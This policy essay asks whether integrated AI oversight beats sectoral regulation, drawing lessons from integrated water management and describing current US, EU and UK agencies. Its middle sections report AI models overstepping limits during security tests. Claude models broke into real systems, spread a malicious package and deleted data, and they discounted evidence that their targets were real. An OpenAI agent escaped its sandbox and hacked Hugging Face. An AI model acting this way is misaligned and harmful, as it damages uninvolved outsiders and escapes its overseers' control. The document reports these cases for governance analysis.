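# Does integrated oversight of AI beat sectoral regulation? The evidence from integrated water management

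## What are fragmented mandates, and why compare AI with water?

Governments can oversee artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. Under sectoral regulation, each existing agency regulates AI within its own field, so a financial supervisor oversees AI in banks, a health regulator AI in hospitals, and a labour inspectorate AI in workplaces. Integrated oversight is any arrangement that makes agencies decide linked questions together. In its lightest form, agencies keep their separate powers but consult one another through a coordinating body. In its strongest form, a single AI regulator takes over those powers.

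The choice matters because AI harms cross agency boundaries. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a legal institute's survey of possible interventions, covers economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. In most governments, different agencies are responsible for each of these. Water policy has had a similar problem for much longer, and reformers have spent decades trying to fix it.

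### Gaps, overlaps and conflicts

A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that law gives to an agency. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021), a blueprint for AI institutions, places mandate under an institution's "purpose", meaning its overall goals and scope of work. It treats "geography" (who takes part and how far jurisdiction reaches) and "capacity" (infrastructure and staff) separately. Separating mandate from capacity is useful because an agency can have a clear mandate but nobody able to carry it out, and hiring more engineers will not help an agency that has no legal power to act on what they find.

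Mandates are fragmented when several agencies share responsibility for one problem in a way that leaves gaps, overlaps or conflicting orders. There is a gap if a companion chatbot that feeds a user's delusions counts as neither a medical device nor a consumer fraud, so that no agency can act. Mandates overlap if a financial supervisor, a data protection authority and an equality body all oversee a bank's AI credit-scoring system. Orders conflict if a privacy regulator tells a developer to delete users' conversations while a security agency tells it to keep them as evidence.

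These hypothetical examples show why no single remedy will work for every problem. If no agency has the power to act on a harm, a legislature has to create that power, because regular meetings among agencies will not. If two orders conflict, someone needs the authority to decide which prevails. Overlap is less clearly a problem. It makes firms file duplicate paperwork, and each agency may wait for the other to act, but a second agency may also catch what the first one missed. Removing every overlap could therefore remove a safeguard.

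### One river, several ministries

Many users share a river. Farms draw water for crops, and cities draw it for drinking and return much of it as sewage. Power stations need it for cooling or to drive turbines, while fish and wetlands need enough to stay in the channel. Governments have commonly put a different ministry in charge of each use.

If the agriculture ministry licenses new irrigation upstream, less water reaches the city to dilute its sewage, and the environment ministry has a pollution problem it did not cause. In a dry summer, the power station may also have to cut its output. All of this can happen while every official acts within their mandate. Economists and policy researchers call this a spillover, where one agency's measure changes harms that another agency is responsible for.

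Water experts who met in Dublin in 1992 estimated that irrigated agriculture accounted for about 80% of the world's water withdrawals, and that many irrigation schemes lost up to 60% of their water before it reached a plant. A ministry whose main task is to raise harvests can therefore affect a river more than the ministry responsible for protecting it.

Lubell and Edelenbos (2013) report a real case of this kind in *Integrated Water Resources Management*, their introduction to a set of studies from thirteen countries. In Poland and the Czech Republic, they write, an agriculture ministry is responsible for water supply and an environment ministry for water quality, and rivalry between the two over limited resources hampers coordination. They also distinguish three kinds of fragmentation in water governance. Functional fragmentation means that different organisations manage parts of the water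 system that depend on one another, such as flood control and supply. Institutional fragmentation means that authorities fail to coordinate within one level of government or between levels. Societal fragmentation means that interest groups do not talk to each other and the wider public has little connection with the decisions. Gaps, overlaps and conflicts are the problems that result from these divisions. Lubell and Edelenbos do not expect anyone to abolish fragmentation, but they think it has to be constantly counteracted.

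### Integrated water resources management

The best-known form of counter-pressure is integrated water resources management (IWRM), which coordinates the management of water, land and related resources across sectors, usually by river basin (the area that drains into one river). Some scholars trace its basic principles back almost a century, but histories of it usually begin in March 1977, when the United Nations held a Water Conference in Mar del Plata, Argentina. It was the first conference of its kind, according to *United Nations Water Conference Action Plan* (Biswas, 1988), and 116 governments attended.

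The governments approved an Action Plan that describes fragmented mandates well. The delegates complained that many countries had divided responsibility for water among numerous agencies without adequate coordination, and that some national laws were incompatible with regional or local rules. They asked each country to adopt a national water policy, ensure real coordination among all the bodies responsible for water, and urgently consider strengthening river basin authorities.

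In practice, however, most countries had weak public water institutions in the late 1970s, and large single-purpose projects dominated their decisions. In *Now you see me, now you don’t*, Bilalova, Valin and colleagues (2025) discuss this older outlook as the "hydraulic mission", in which the state plans large works from the top down to supply more water, control floods and produce food and energy. They list no ecological goal for it.

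The ideas took their modern form in Dublin in January 1992, at the International Conference on Water and the Environment. Five hundred people took part, including experts whom a hundred governments had designated. *The Dublin Statement on Water and Sustainable Development* (1992), which they adopted at the closing session, rests on four principles:

1. Fresh water is finite and vulnerable, so managers should link land and water uses across the whole of a catchment or aquifer.
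2. Users, planners and policy-makers at all levels should take part, with decisions at the lowest appropriate level.
3. Women play a central part in providing, managing and safeguarding water.
4. Water has an economic value in all its competing uses, although the participants put first the right of all people to clean water and sanitation at an affordable price.

The participants also named the river basin as the most appropriate planning unit. They addressed the text to the world leaders who would meet that June at the UN environment conference in Rio de Janeiro. The first two principles are in tension, because managing a whole catchment moves decisions up to someone who can see all of it, while deciding at the lowest appropriate level moves them down towards the people who use the water. The participants left each country to find the balance, and Lubell and Edelenbos remark that the principles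 contain little information about how to achieve them.

The Global Water Partnership, a donor-supported international network, took on that job. The United Nations Development Programme and the World Bank had proposed the network during the 1990s, and it dates from 1996. According to *Framework and Function of Integrated Water Resources Management* (2024), a review of the field, fifteen members of its technical committee worked from 1996 to 1999 on a discussion paper, which was issued in 2000. Their definition, still the common one, describes IWRM as a process that promotes the coordinated development and management of water, land and related resources. Its aim is to get the most economic and social welfare from these resources, fairly and while keeping vital ecosystems sustainable.

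Critics have said that this definition promises too much. Biswas, who had reviewed the Mar del Plata plan, later identified 41 sets of issues that IWRM was supposed to integrate, and doubted that it would succeed. *Pathways to water sustainability?* (Bilalova, Newig and colleagues, 2023) reports a further objection from the water scholar François Molle, that efficiency, equity and environmental protection mostly conflict with one another, and that less powerful parties fare badly when these goals are traded off. Molle also called IWRM a "nirvana concept", an ideal that hardly anyone opposes and from which each party can pick whatever suits its own agenda. The definition gives a ministry no guidance on whether irrigation or wetlands should get priority when they compete for the same water.

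Proposals for "integrated" oversight of AI presumably have the same problem. The word means little unless the proposal specifies which decisions agencies must make together and who decides when they disagree.

### Indicator 6.5.1

IWRM spread quickly. Governments at the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development called for national IWRM and water efficiency strategies by 2005, and donors began to require IWRM in project proposals. In 2015, UN member states included it in the Sustainable Development Goals, their targets for 2030. Kosolapova and Wagner (2026) note that Goal 6, on water and sanitation, was the first single internationally agreed framework to cover the entire water cycle. Under target 6.5, member states committed to implement IWRM at all levels by 2030, including across borders as appropriate.

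A target of this sort needs a measure, and indicator 6.5.1 supplies it. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and UNEP's *SDG Indicator 6.5.1*, the UN Environment Programme's guide to the indicator, lists four dimensions of implementation:

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Enabling environment | Policies, laws and plans |
| Institutions and participation | Public bodies, coordination among them, and the involvement of stakeholders |
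| Management instruments | The tools that let officials make informed decisions |
| Financing | Budgets and ways of raising money for water management |

Governments score themselves by completing a survey of 33 questions across the four dimensions, as Bilalova, Newig and colleagues explain. The global average rose from 49% in 2017 to 54% in 2020 and 57% in 2023, according to *Global Reporting on SDG Indicator 6.5.1* by UNEP-DHI, the centre that helps countries with the reporting. So far, 191 countries have reported at least once, and 137 of them have reported in all three rounds. If the average kept rising at that pace, it would reach about 66% in 2030, well short of full implementation. A fourth round began in 2026, and UNEP-DHI asked countries for first drafts of the survey by 5 June in its *Launch of the 2026 SDG 6.5.1 Data Drive*.

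A high score on indicator 6.5.1 means that a government reports having laws, institutions, tools and money in place. It doesn't measure whether the country's rivers are any healthier, so researchers have had to test that with other data. The review of IWRM's framework and function helps to explain why a high score need not mean healthier rivers. IWRM can be a framework, a set of institutional arrangements that could in principle exist anywhere, or a process, the steps by which particular people work through a particular problem, such as a dispute over a reservoir. Indicator 6.5.1 mostly tracks the framework, and only case studies give a good view of the process. A survey that counted national AI councils and AI strategies would presumably also show little about how people work through particular problems.

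### From rivers to AI

Harms from AI are linked across fields, somewhat as the uses of a river are, and separate agencies are responsible for dealing with them. Water officials have been attempting integration since at least the 1990s, in rich and poor countries and under very different constitutions, so researchers have had time to examine the results. Integrated oversight of AI has no record of that length. The water record can be useful without being a success story. Almost half a century after Mar del Plata, *Governing Water as a System* (2026), a position paper from the Stockholm International Water Institute, still describes water governance as fragmented across sectors and scales. An AI regulator might learn more from the reasons for this fragmentation than from the Dublin principles.

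The comparison between AI and water is an analogy that nobody seems to have tested. AI has no boundary as obvious as that of a river basin, for example, which can be drawn on a map. The water record is also harder to interpret than its length suggests. IWRM's founders conceded that any comparison of the situation with and without it "can, at best, be speculative".

No published study appears to apply IWRM, or the experience of river basin organisations, to the agencies that oversee AI. Much of the writing that covers both subjects instead treats AI as a tool for water managers. Examples include *Artificial intelligence reshapes river basin governance* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2025) and the Global Water Partnership's essay *The AI imperative*, which describes AI as a new tool with enormous possibilities and equally enormous risks.

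Some AI researchers have borrowed from environmental policy more generally. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) borrows "adaptive governance", a concept that environmental scholars developed after earlier management regimes failed to cope with uncertainty. On this view, rules should change as regulators learn, and rules for generative AI should keep pace with rapid, repeated revisions to the models. Water scholars also draw on this theory, and Lubell and Edelenbos count it as one of three ways of defining IWRM. However, it is mainly about how quickly an institution learns, and much less about how several agencies should divide or share their powers.

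*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) comes closest to comparing AI with water itself. It starts from the work of Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for studying how communities manage common-pool resources. It is costly to exclude people from these resources, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that people sharing such a resource would ruin it. Ostrom found irrigation systems, groundwater basins, fisheries and forests that their users had governed for a long time under their own rules, and she identified eight design principles that the lasting cases tended to share. These include clear boundaries, monitoring by people accountable to the users, penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offence, cheap ways to settle disputes and, for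 large systems, several nested layers of organisation.

Garrido-Merchán applies the eight principles to five layers of AI: data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy. Copying a dataset, unlike drawing water, leaves as much for everyone else. But Garrido-Merchán argues that curating, documenting and hosting the dataset uses up scarce effort, so a community has to make rules about who contributes. Data trusts, in which a trustee manages pooled data for the people it concerns, are one resulting arrangement.

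The reply is reasonable for data, but it addresses a different problem from fragmented mandates. Garrido-Merchán compares the commons with private ownership and with a state regulator that imposes rules. This treats the state as a single actor, whereas fragmented mandates arise inside the state, among agencies that each have legal powers but do not share a budget or a minister.

Ostrom's work on polycentric governance, in which independent centres of decision take account of one another, does address that problem. Ostrom argued that several overlapping centres of authority can manage a complex resource effectively without a single centre above them. If this also holds for AI agencies, which is again an inference, then linked harms alone do not justify a single regulator. Its advocates would also have to show that separate agencies cannot be brought to take account of each other's decisions.

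## How does an AI risk in one agency's field affect another's?

Whether separate agencies can handle linked AI harms depends partly on how the harms are linked. Risks in different fields are coupled if they share a cause, if one triggers another, or if the same measure changes them both. Four kinds of link matter for oversight, and each has a rough counterpart on a river.

| Link | What happens | On a river |
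|---|---|---|
| Common source | One flaw or event harms several fields at once | A drought cuts supply to farms, cities and power stations |
| Cascade | Harm in one field sets off harm in another | Low flow leaves sewage undiluted, and the polluted water kills fish |
| Conflict of aims | A measure that helps one field hurts another | New irrigation raises harvests and dries out a wetland |
| Shared information | One agency holds facts that another needs | A dam operator knows about a release before the flood agency downstream does |

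One incident can contain several of these links.

### One source, several harms

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which led users to trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to harm themselves or others. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), Arizona further alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

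If the chatbot's agreeable design caused most of these harms to health, child safety and privacy, the agencies in each field would see only their own part of the problem, and a single change to the product might reduce all of these harms. That causal claim is harder to prove than any one of the harms, because it requires evidence that a less agreeable chatbot does less harm in all three fields. If the claim is wrong, each harm needs its own remedy and agencies have less reason to act together. OpenAI points to the protections it has built, including parental controls and break reminders. The incidents in the complaints may also all predate August, when it introduced a version for teenagers.

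The states also accuse OpenAI of creating AI agents that hacked into other companies. If the states are right, the common source of this and the other alleged harms is a developer that put profit ahead of safety, since a chatbot's agreeableness can't explain the hacking. Some of the suits ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Consumer protection law could therefore end up shaping research on the most capable models, which is far outside its usual scope.

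Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provides better evidence of a common source. In September 2026 it assessed four incidents in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The testers told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all the exercises.

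Four Claude models attacked real targets in seven runs. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because their names were similar, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In many countries, a cybersecurity agency would deal with the malicious package and a data protection authority would deal with the user data.

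The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked what they found there. Anthropic identified two recurring behaviours: biased reasoning, in which a model discounts evidence that its surroundings are real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. When its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and added clues that the target was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated replica of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

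This is good evidence that several models share a flaw, but weaker evidence that the flaw reaches everyday uses, since Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. In finance, the worry is based on the structure of the market. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) warn in *The Agentic Regulator* that financial firms depend heavily on a limited set of outside vendors' models, which makes the sector vulnerable to attacks on those models.

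Misuse in different fields can also have a common source. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven harm areas, including cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Police, election authorities and health agencies are all affected by how well one company's safeguards work.

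### The Binance cascade

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. They had spent five months preparing. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, sets out the sequence from Binance's own incident report:

1. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that contained malware. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already gathered information about the engineer's duties and colleagues.
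2. In September, they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, through a recruitment platform. After several interviews for a post at a company that did not exist, including a video call with its supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test with malware in it.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
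4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. They emptied the first five wallets within four minutes.

The harm then spread beyond the company. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the exchange shut down for several days while it used its reserves to replace the stolen coins. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies this. US agencies have repeatedly warned that stolen cryptocurrency is a major source of funding for the country's weapons programmes (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). On that account, a fake job offer led to a security breach, then a financial loss, and finally a problem for officials who try to stop the spread of weapons.

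The evidence for the steps up to the theft comes from Binance's detailed investigation. The link from theft to weapons is inferred from the FBI's attribution and North Korea's past use of such money, not from tracing these particular coins. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes what it steals to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, so the regime may receive much less than the reported total.

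AI's role in the hack was also limited. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the new element was the hijacking of the victim's own AI tool. The other steps used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter and reused credentials, and "none of it required a model". Better control of the AI tool would have removed one step, but the attackers might have found another way to the two developers' computers.

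Segal's preferred remedy, which does not involve AI, is for employees to run unvetted code only on a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer they can delete afterwards). Had they done so, the malicious coding test would have reached nothing of value. The easiest place to stop a cascade can therefore be early in the chain, in a field whose agency suffers none of the later harm and has little reason of its own to act.

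### What the employment studies support

Labour came into the Binance case through recruitment fraud. People usually think of a different link, in which AI replaces workers and the damage spreads from there. Studies published in 2026 give mixed evidence on whether AI is replacing workers.

The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though their paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. In *Generative AI* (2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics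 in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

The American and French findings are compatible. A firm that keeps its staff but hires fewer beginners will show a gap among young workers before its total headcount changes. The Canadian result is a reason not to attribute the whole gap to AI, because something else must explain the fall in jobs that AI barely affects, and it may also affect exposed jobs.

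None of this shows that job losses lead to harm in other fields. Displaced workers may plausibly be easier targets for fake recruiters, but figures on hiring and headcount can't test that. Segal argued that an employee who suspects a job interview was a trap has a personal reason not to report it, because doing so means admitting to having looked for work elsewhere. He added that he had no information that this had happened at Binance. So a labour ministry and a cybersecurity agency already have a documented reason to share warnings about fake recruiters, but a much weaker reason to treat automation as a security problem.

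### Tests that harm outsiders

To learn how dangerous a model could be, testers often switch off the safeguards that would normally restrain it. Security officials benefit from knowing what a model can do before criminals find out, but other people may bear the risk. The models in the four Claude incidents ran without the cyber safeguards that accompany Anthropic's released models, and they broke into organisations that had no part in the tests. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. (Classifiers are filters that detect and stop misuse.)

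Something similar had happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when an experimental agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states complained in a letter that OpenAI had run the agent without its usual classifiers and without confirming that the environment was isolated.

Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. If so, better engineering would remove most of the conflict, though it would take time and money. But it would not have helped in the case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, again without cyber safeguards, and the model took a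 series of unauthorised actions online. A sealed test protects outsiders but may reveal less about how a model behaves in the real world. Someone has to decide how much risk to outsiders is acceptable for a more realistic test, and a body responsible for security will tend to consider the benefits of realism more fully than that risk.

Of these cases, the institute's test most resembles the example of the irrigation ministry polluting a city's water without breaking any rule, but it is only one case. Companies ran the other tests, and none of the incidents involved two agencies giving a developer contradictory orders.

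### Who knows what

Information helped limit the losses at Binance. The US Secret Service said it worked with the industry and the Justice Department within minutes of the attack to freeze a significant part of the money. Two days later the FBI published a list of the thieves' cryptocurrency addresses and urged exchanges to block them. Security experts cited by Greig said that about $3 billion, nearly half the total, was frozen by 2 November.

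Much of the remaining money was not stopped. The blockchain analysis firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets. The funds moved to a new wallet every 25 seconds, and Elliptic warned that static lists could not keep up. Several trading platforms said they were decentralised and could not stop anyone's transactions. Shared facts are therefore useful only to recipients who can act on them, and in this case they were useful only for a short time.

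The authorities had to ask OpenAI for the facts about the Hugging Face hack. In early August, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to the company.

Sometimes the developer doesn't know about an incident either. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that the company disclosed in July 2026 after searching roughly 141,000 test transcripts. That search missed some transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator, the company found a fourth incident, a break-in from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. No regulator could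 have learned of the January break-in from Anthropic for some seven months, because Anthropic had not noticed it.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which a developer trains a model, a deployer adapts it and a user such as a bank puts it to work. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, and users may not know about those weaknesses. Commercial confidentiality stops companies sharing some of this knowledge, and some risks appear only when parts of the chain interact. The paper analyses legal regimes, mainly British and European, and doesn't measure how often these problems cause harm. Its argument still implies a limit to information sharing among agencies, because a financial supervisor and an AI regulator could pool everything they know and miss a risk that nobody has yet seen.

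### When deciding together pays

Joint decisions take extra time and staff. Two invented examples show what has to be weighed against that. In the first, an agency can choose between two measures, and the harm falls on a field it isn't responsible for.

| | Benefit to the agency | Cost to the agency | Harm to the other field | Net for the agency | Net for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
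| Measure B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

If the agency decides alone, it picks measure A, which gives it a benefit of 8, over B, which gives it 5. Counting everyone, B is better, with a net benefit of 4 against 2. Deciding jointly adds 2, so if the burden of meetings, studies and delay is greater than 2, it is better to let the agency decide alone and accept the worse measure.

The gain from moving from A to B is also uneven, since the agency loses 3 while the other field avoids a loss of 5. The two agencies could agree on B if the other field's agency could offer something worth between 3 and 5 in return. Otherwise, someone above them has to impose B.

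If measure A did the other field less than 4 of harm instead of 6, A would be the better choice overall and a joint decision would change nothing. The result therefore depends on an estimate that agencies will often disagree about, and it isn't obvious how to compare a bank's losses with a teenager's distress.

Agencies can also fail in the opposite way, by not taking a measure that would benefit them all. Suppose that a shared laboratory for testing AI models costs 5 and brings each of four agencies a benefit of 3. Any agency that paid for it alone would lose 2, so none does. Yet the four together would gain 12, a net benefit of 7. Two agencies could split the cost and each come out ahead by 0.5, but the other two would then get their 3 for free, and every agency would rather be one of those. Joint action is therefore worthwhile as long as coordinating it costs less than 7.

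The two examples lead to the same condition. Let *G* be the total net benefit, across all fields, of the measures that agencies would take together, minus that of the measures they take separately. Let *C* be the full cost of deciding jointly, including delay and any loss of specialist knowledge. Integration pays when

*G* > *C*.

In the examples, *G* is 2 and 7. But this assumes a joint body makes the better choice. If it does so with probability *p* and otherwise changes nothing, the condition becomes *pG* > *C*.

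A permanent body also has running costs, which it has to spread over its decisions. Suppose that it costs *F* a year to run, handles *n* linked decisions a year, and gains *g* from each one that it gets right, at an extra cost of *c* per decision. It pays when

*n*(*pg* − *c*) > *F*.

With a gain of 2 from each good decision, an extra cost of 1 per decision and a yearly cost of 10, a body that always chose well would need more than ten such decisions a year to justify itself. If it chose well only half the time, the expected gain from each decision would equal the extra cost, and no number of decisions would cover the yearly cost.

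## Which agencies oversee AI now, and what falls between them?

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all leave most AI oversight to agencies older than today's AI. The table lists the main bodies in four fields.

| Field | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Commerce Department (export controls, model testing); intelligence agencies | The Commission's AI Office (the most capable models); member states keep defence and national security | AI Security Institute (model testing); National Cyber Security Centre |
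| Labour | Department of Labor; Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | National labour and equality bodies | Health and Safety Executive; Equality and Human Rights Commission |
| Information | Federal Trade Commission; state attorneys general | The Commission (largest platforms); national media and data protection authorities | Ofcom (online platforms); Information Commissioner's Office (personal data) |
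| Safety | Food and Drug Administration (medical devices); road safety regulator | National product and sector regulators | Medicines and medical devices regulator; product safety office |

Almost all of these bodies regulate what people do with AI in one field. The main exceptions are three bodies in the security row, which deal with the models themselves and have very different powers. The AI Office can fine a developer, while the AI Security Institute can only report what it finds. The Commerce Department has no AI statute to enforce, but in June 2026 it found that it could use export law for much the same purpose.

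### How an export rule took two models off the market

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review in which federal agencies could spend up to a month checking each of the most advanced models for national security threats before its public release. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) saw this as the framework for a workable regime but regretted that it was not mandatory. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) was more worried that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking, a concern that looked well founded by 12 June.

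On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, which it had offered to only a few users because of cybersecurity fears. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, reconstruct what followed from the accounts of three anonymous officials. On 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the White House that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with the discussions said the administration had asked for Amazon's views. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. The Treasury secretary, the national cyber director and the White House chief of staff all joined the discussions.

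No federal AI law gave these officials the power to block an unsafe model. Export law gave them a roundabout way to do it:

1. Export rules apply to people as well as to borders. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the rules treat this as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call it a "deemed export".
2. On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Chen (2026), in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, this included Anthropic's own foreign employees.
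3. Anthropic can't verify its users' nationality at scale, so it switched off both models for everyone.
4. Commerce could then choose who got access back. About two weeks later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that a list of trusted partners could use Mythos 5 without an export licence, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports. Both models returned on 1 July.

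In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, describes the controls as unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export law a strained fit, partly because outputs a user has not yet requested do not exist, and the bureau that runs export controls has said that potential access alone is not a release. Commerce also could not easily have put the models on its control list, because the category for model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) was to come from a Biden-era rule that the bureau rescinded in May 2025.

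The power also fitted the concern badly. An American can get around a model's safeguards as easily as a foreigner can. The ban on foreign access dealt with the problem only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two apart. If it had been able to check users' nationality, the order would have left Fable open to every American. The order would have achieved even less against a model whose weights anyone can download. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

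*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding and said the directive did not specify the security concern. But AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) also quotes the company as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". So even the company that lost its two best models for almost three weeks accepted that the law had a gap.

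Officials filled that gap with a power meant for another purpose, which created a conflict. Developers who read the order of 2 June would have thought that review was voluntary, but ten days later one of them needed a licence. More coordination would not have prevented this, because officials from several parts of government had already discussed the decision together but lacked a standard for making it. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's similar argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

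### A voluntary framework and fifty states

In June, OpenAI initially limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, though it was nominally voluntary. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner lists basic questions that outsiders could not answer, such as which models it covers and whether developers may share models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where Conner has led technology policy, quotes a description of the covered models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If that is the test, the set of covered models will change with every major release.

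Nobody has shown that developers comply because they fear another export order, though it is a reasonable guess, since they have seen what Commerce can do. A framework that depends on that threat has little influence over a developer that publishes its weights.

The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A president can't create statutory powers by announcing a task force, so its members have to rely on the powers their agencies already have. Clayton may be able to settle disputes among security agencies, but his appointment doesn't obviously help labour or consumer protection.

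The states are responsible for much of the rest. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to report critical safety incidents to the state. State attorneys general enforce consumer protection law, and some are seeking court-ordered limits on self-improving models at OpenAI. If a court granted those limits, OpenAI could have federal approval to release a model that a state court had told it to stop developing.

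### Brussels and fifteen Irish authorities

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, authority over general-purpose models and leaves most other AI systems to national authorities. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must test them for weaknesses and report serious incidents to the Office. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates models, but only the AI Office could act on its findings.

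The Act's bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, were due to apply that same month. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, many national authorities have a mandate over high-risk AI but no duties to enforce.

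In September 2025 Ireland's government named 15 competent authorities to share the national part of the work. They include the Central Bank and the regulators for data protection, media, telecoms, utilities, railways, public transport, competition and medicines. The others are the workplace safety and workplace relations bodies, the public health service, the office that inspects ships, and two government ministers. The advantage is that people who already know a sector supervise AI in it.

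The drawback appears when one system is used in more than one sector. Suppose a Dublin bank uses the same general-purpose model to screen job applicants and assess loans, and the model is biased against older people. The workplace relations body would be the natural supervisor for the hiring, and the Central Bank for the loans. The data protection authority has an interest in both, so it overlaps with the other two. The AI Office in Brussels supervises the model but neither of the bank's uses of it. This leaves a gap, because nobody in Ireland is responsible for the bias in the model itself, and the AI Office may never hear of its effects at the bank.

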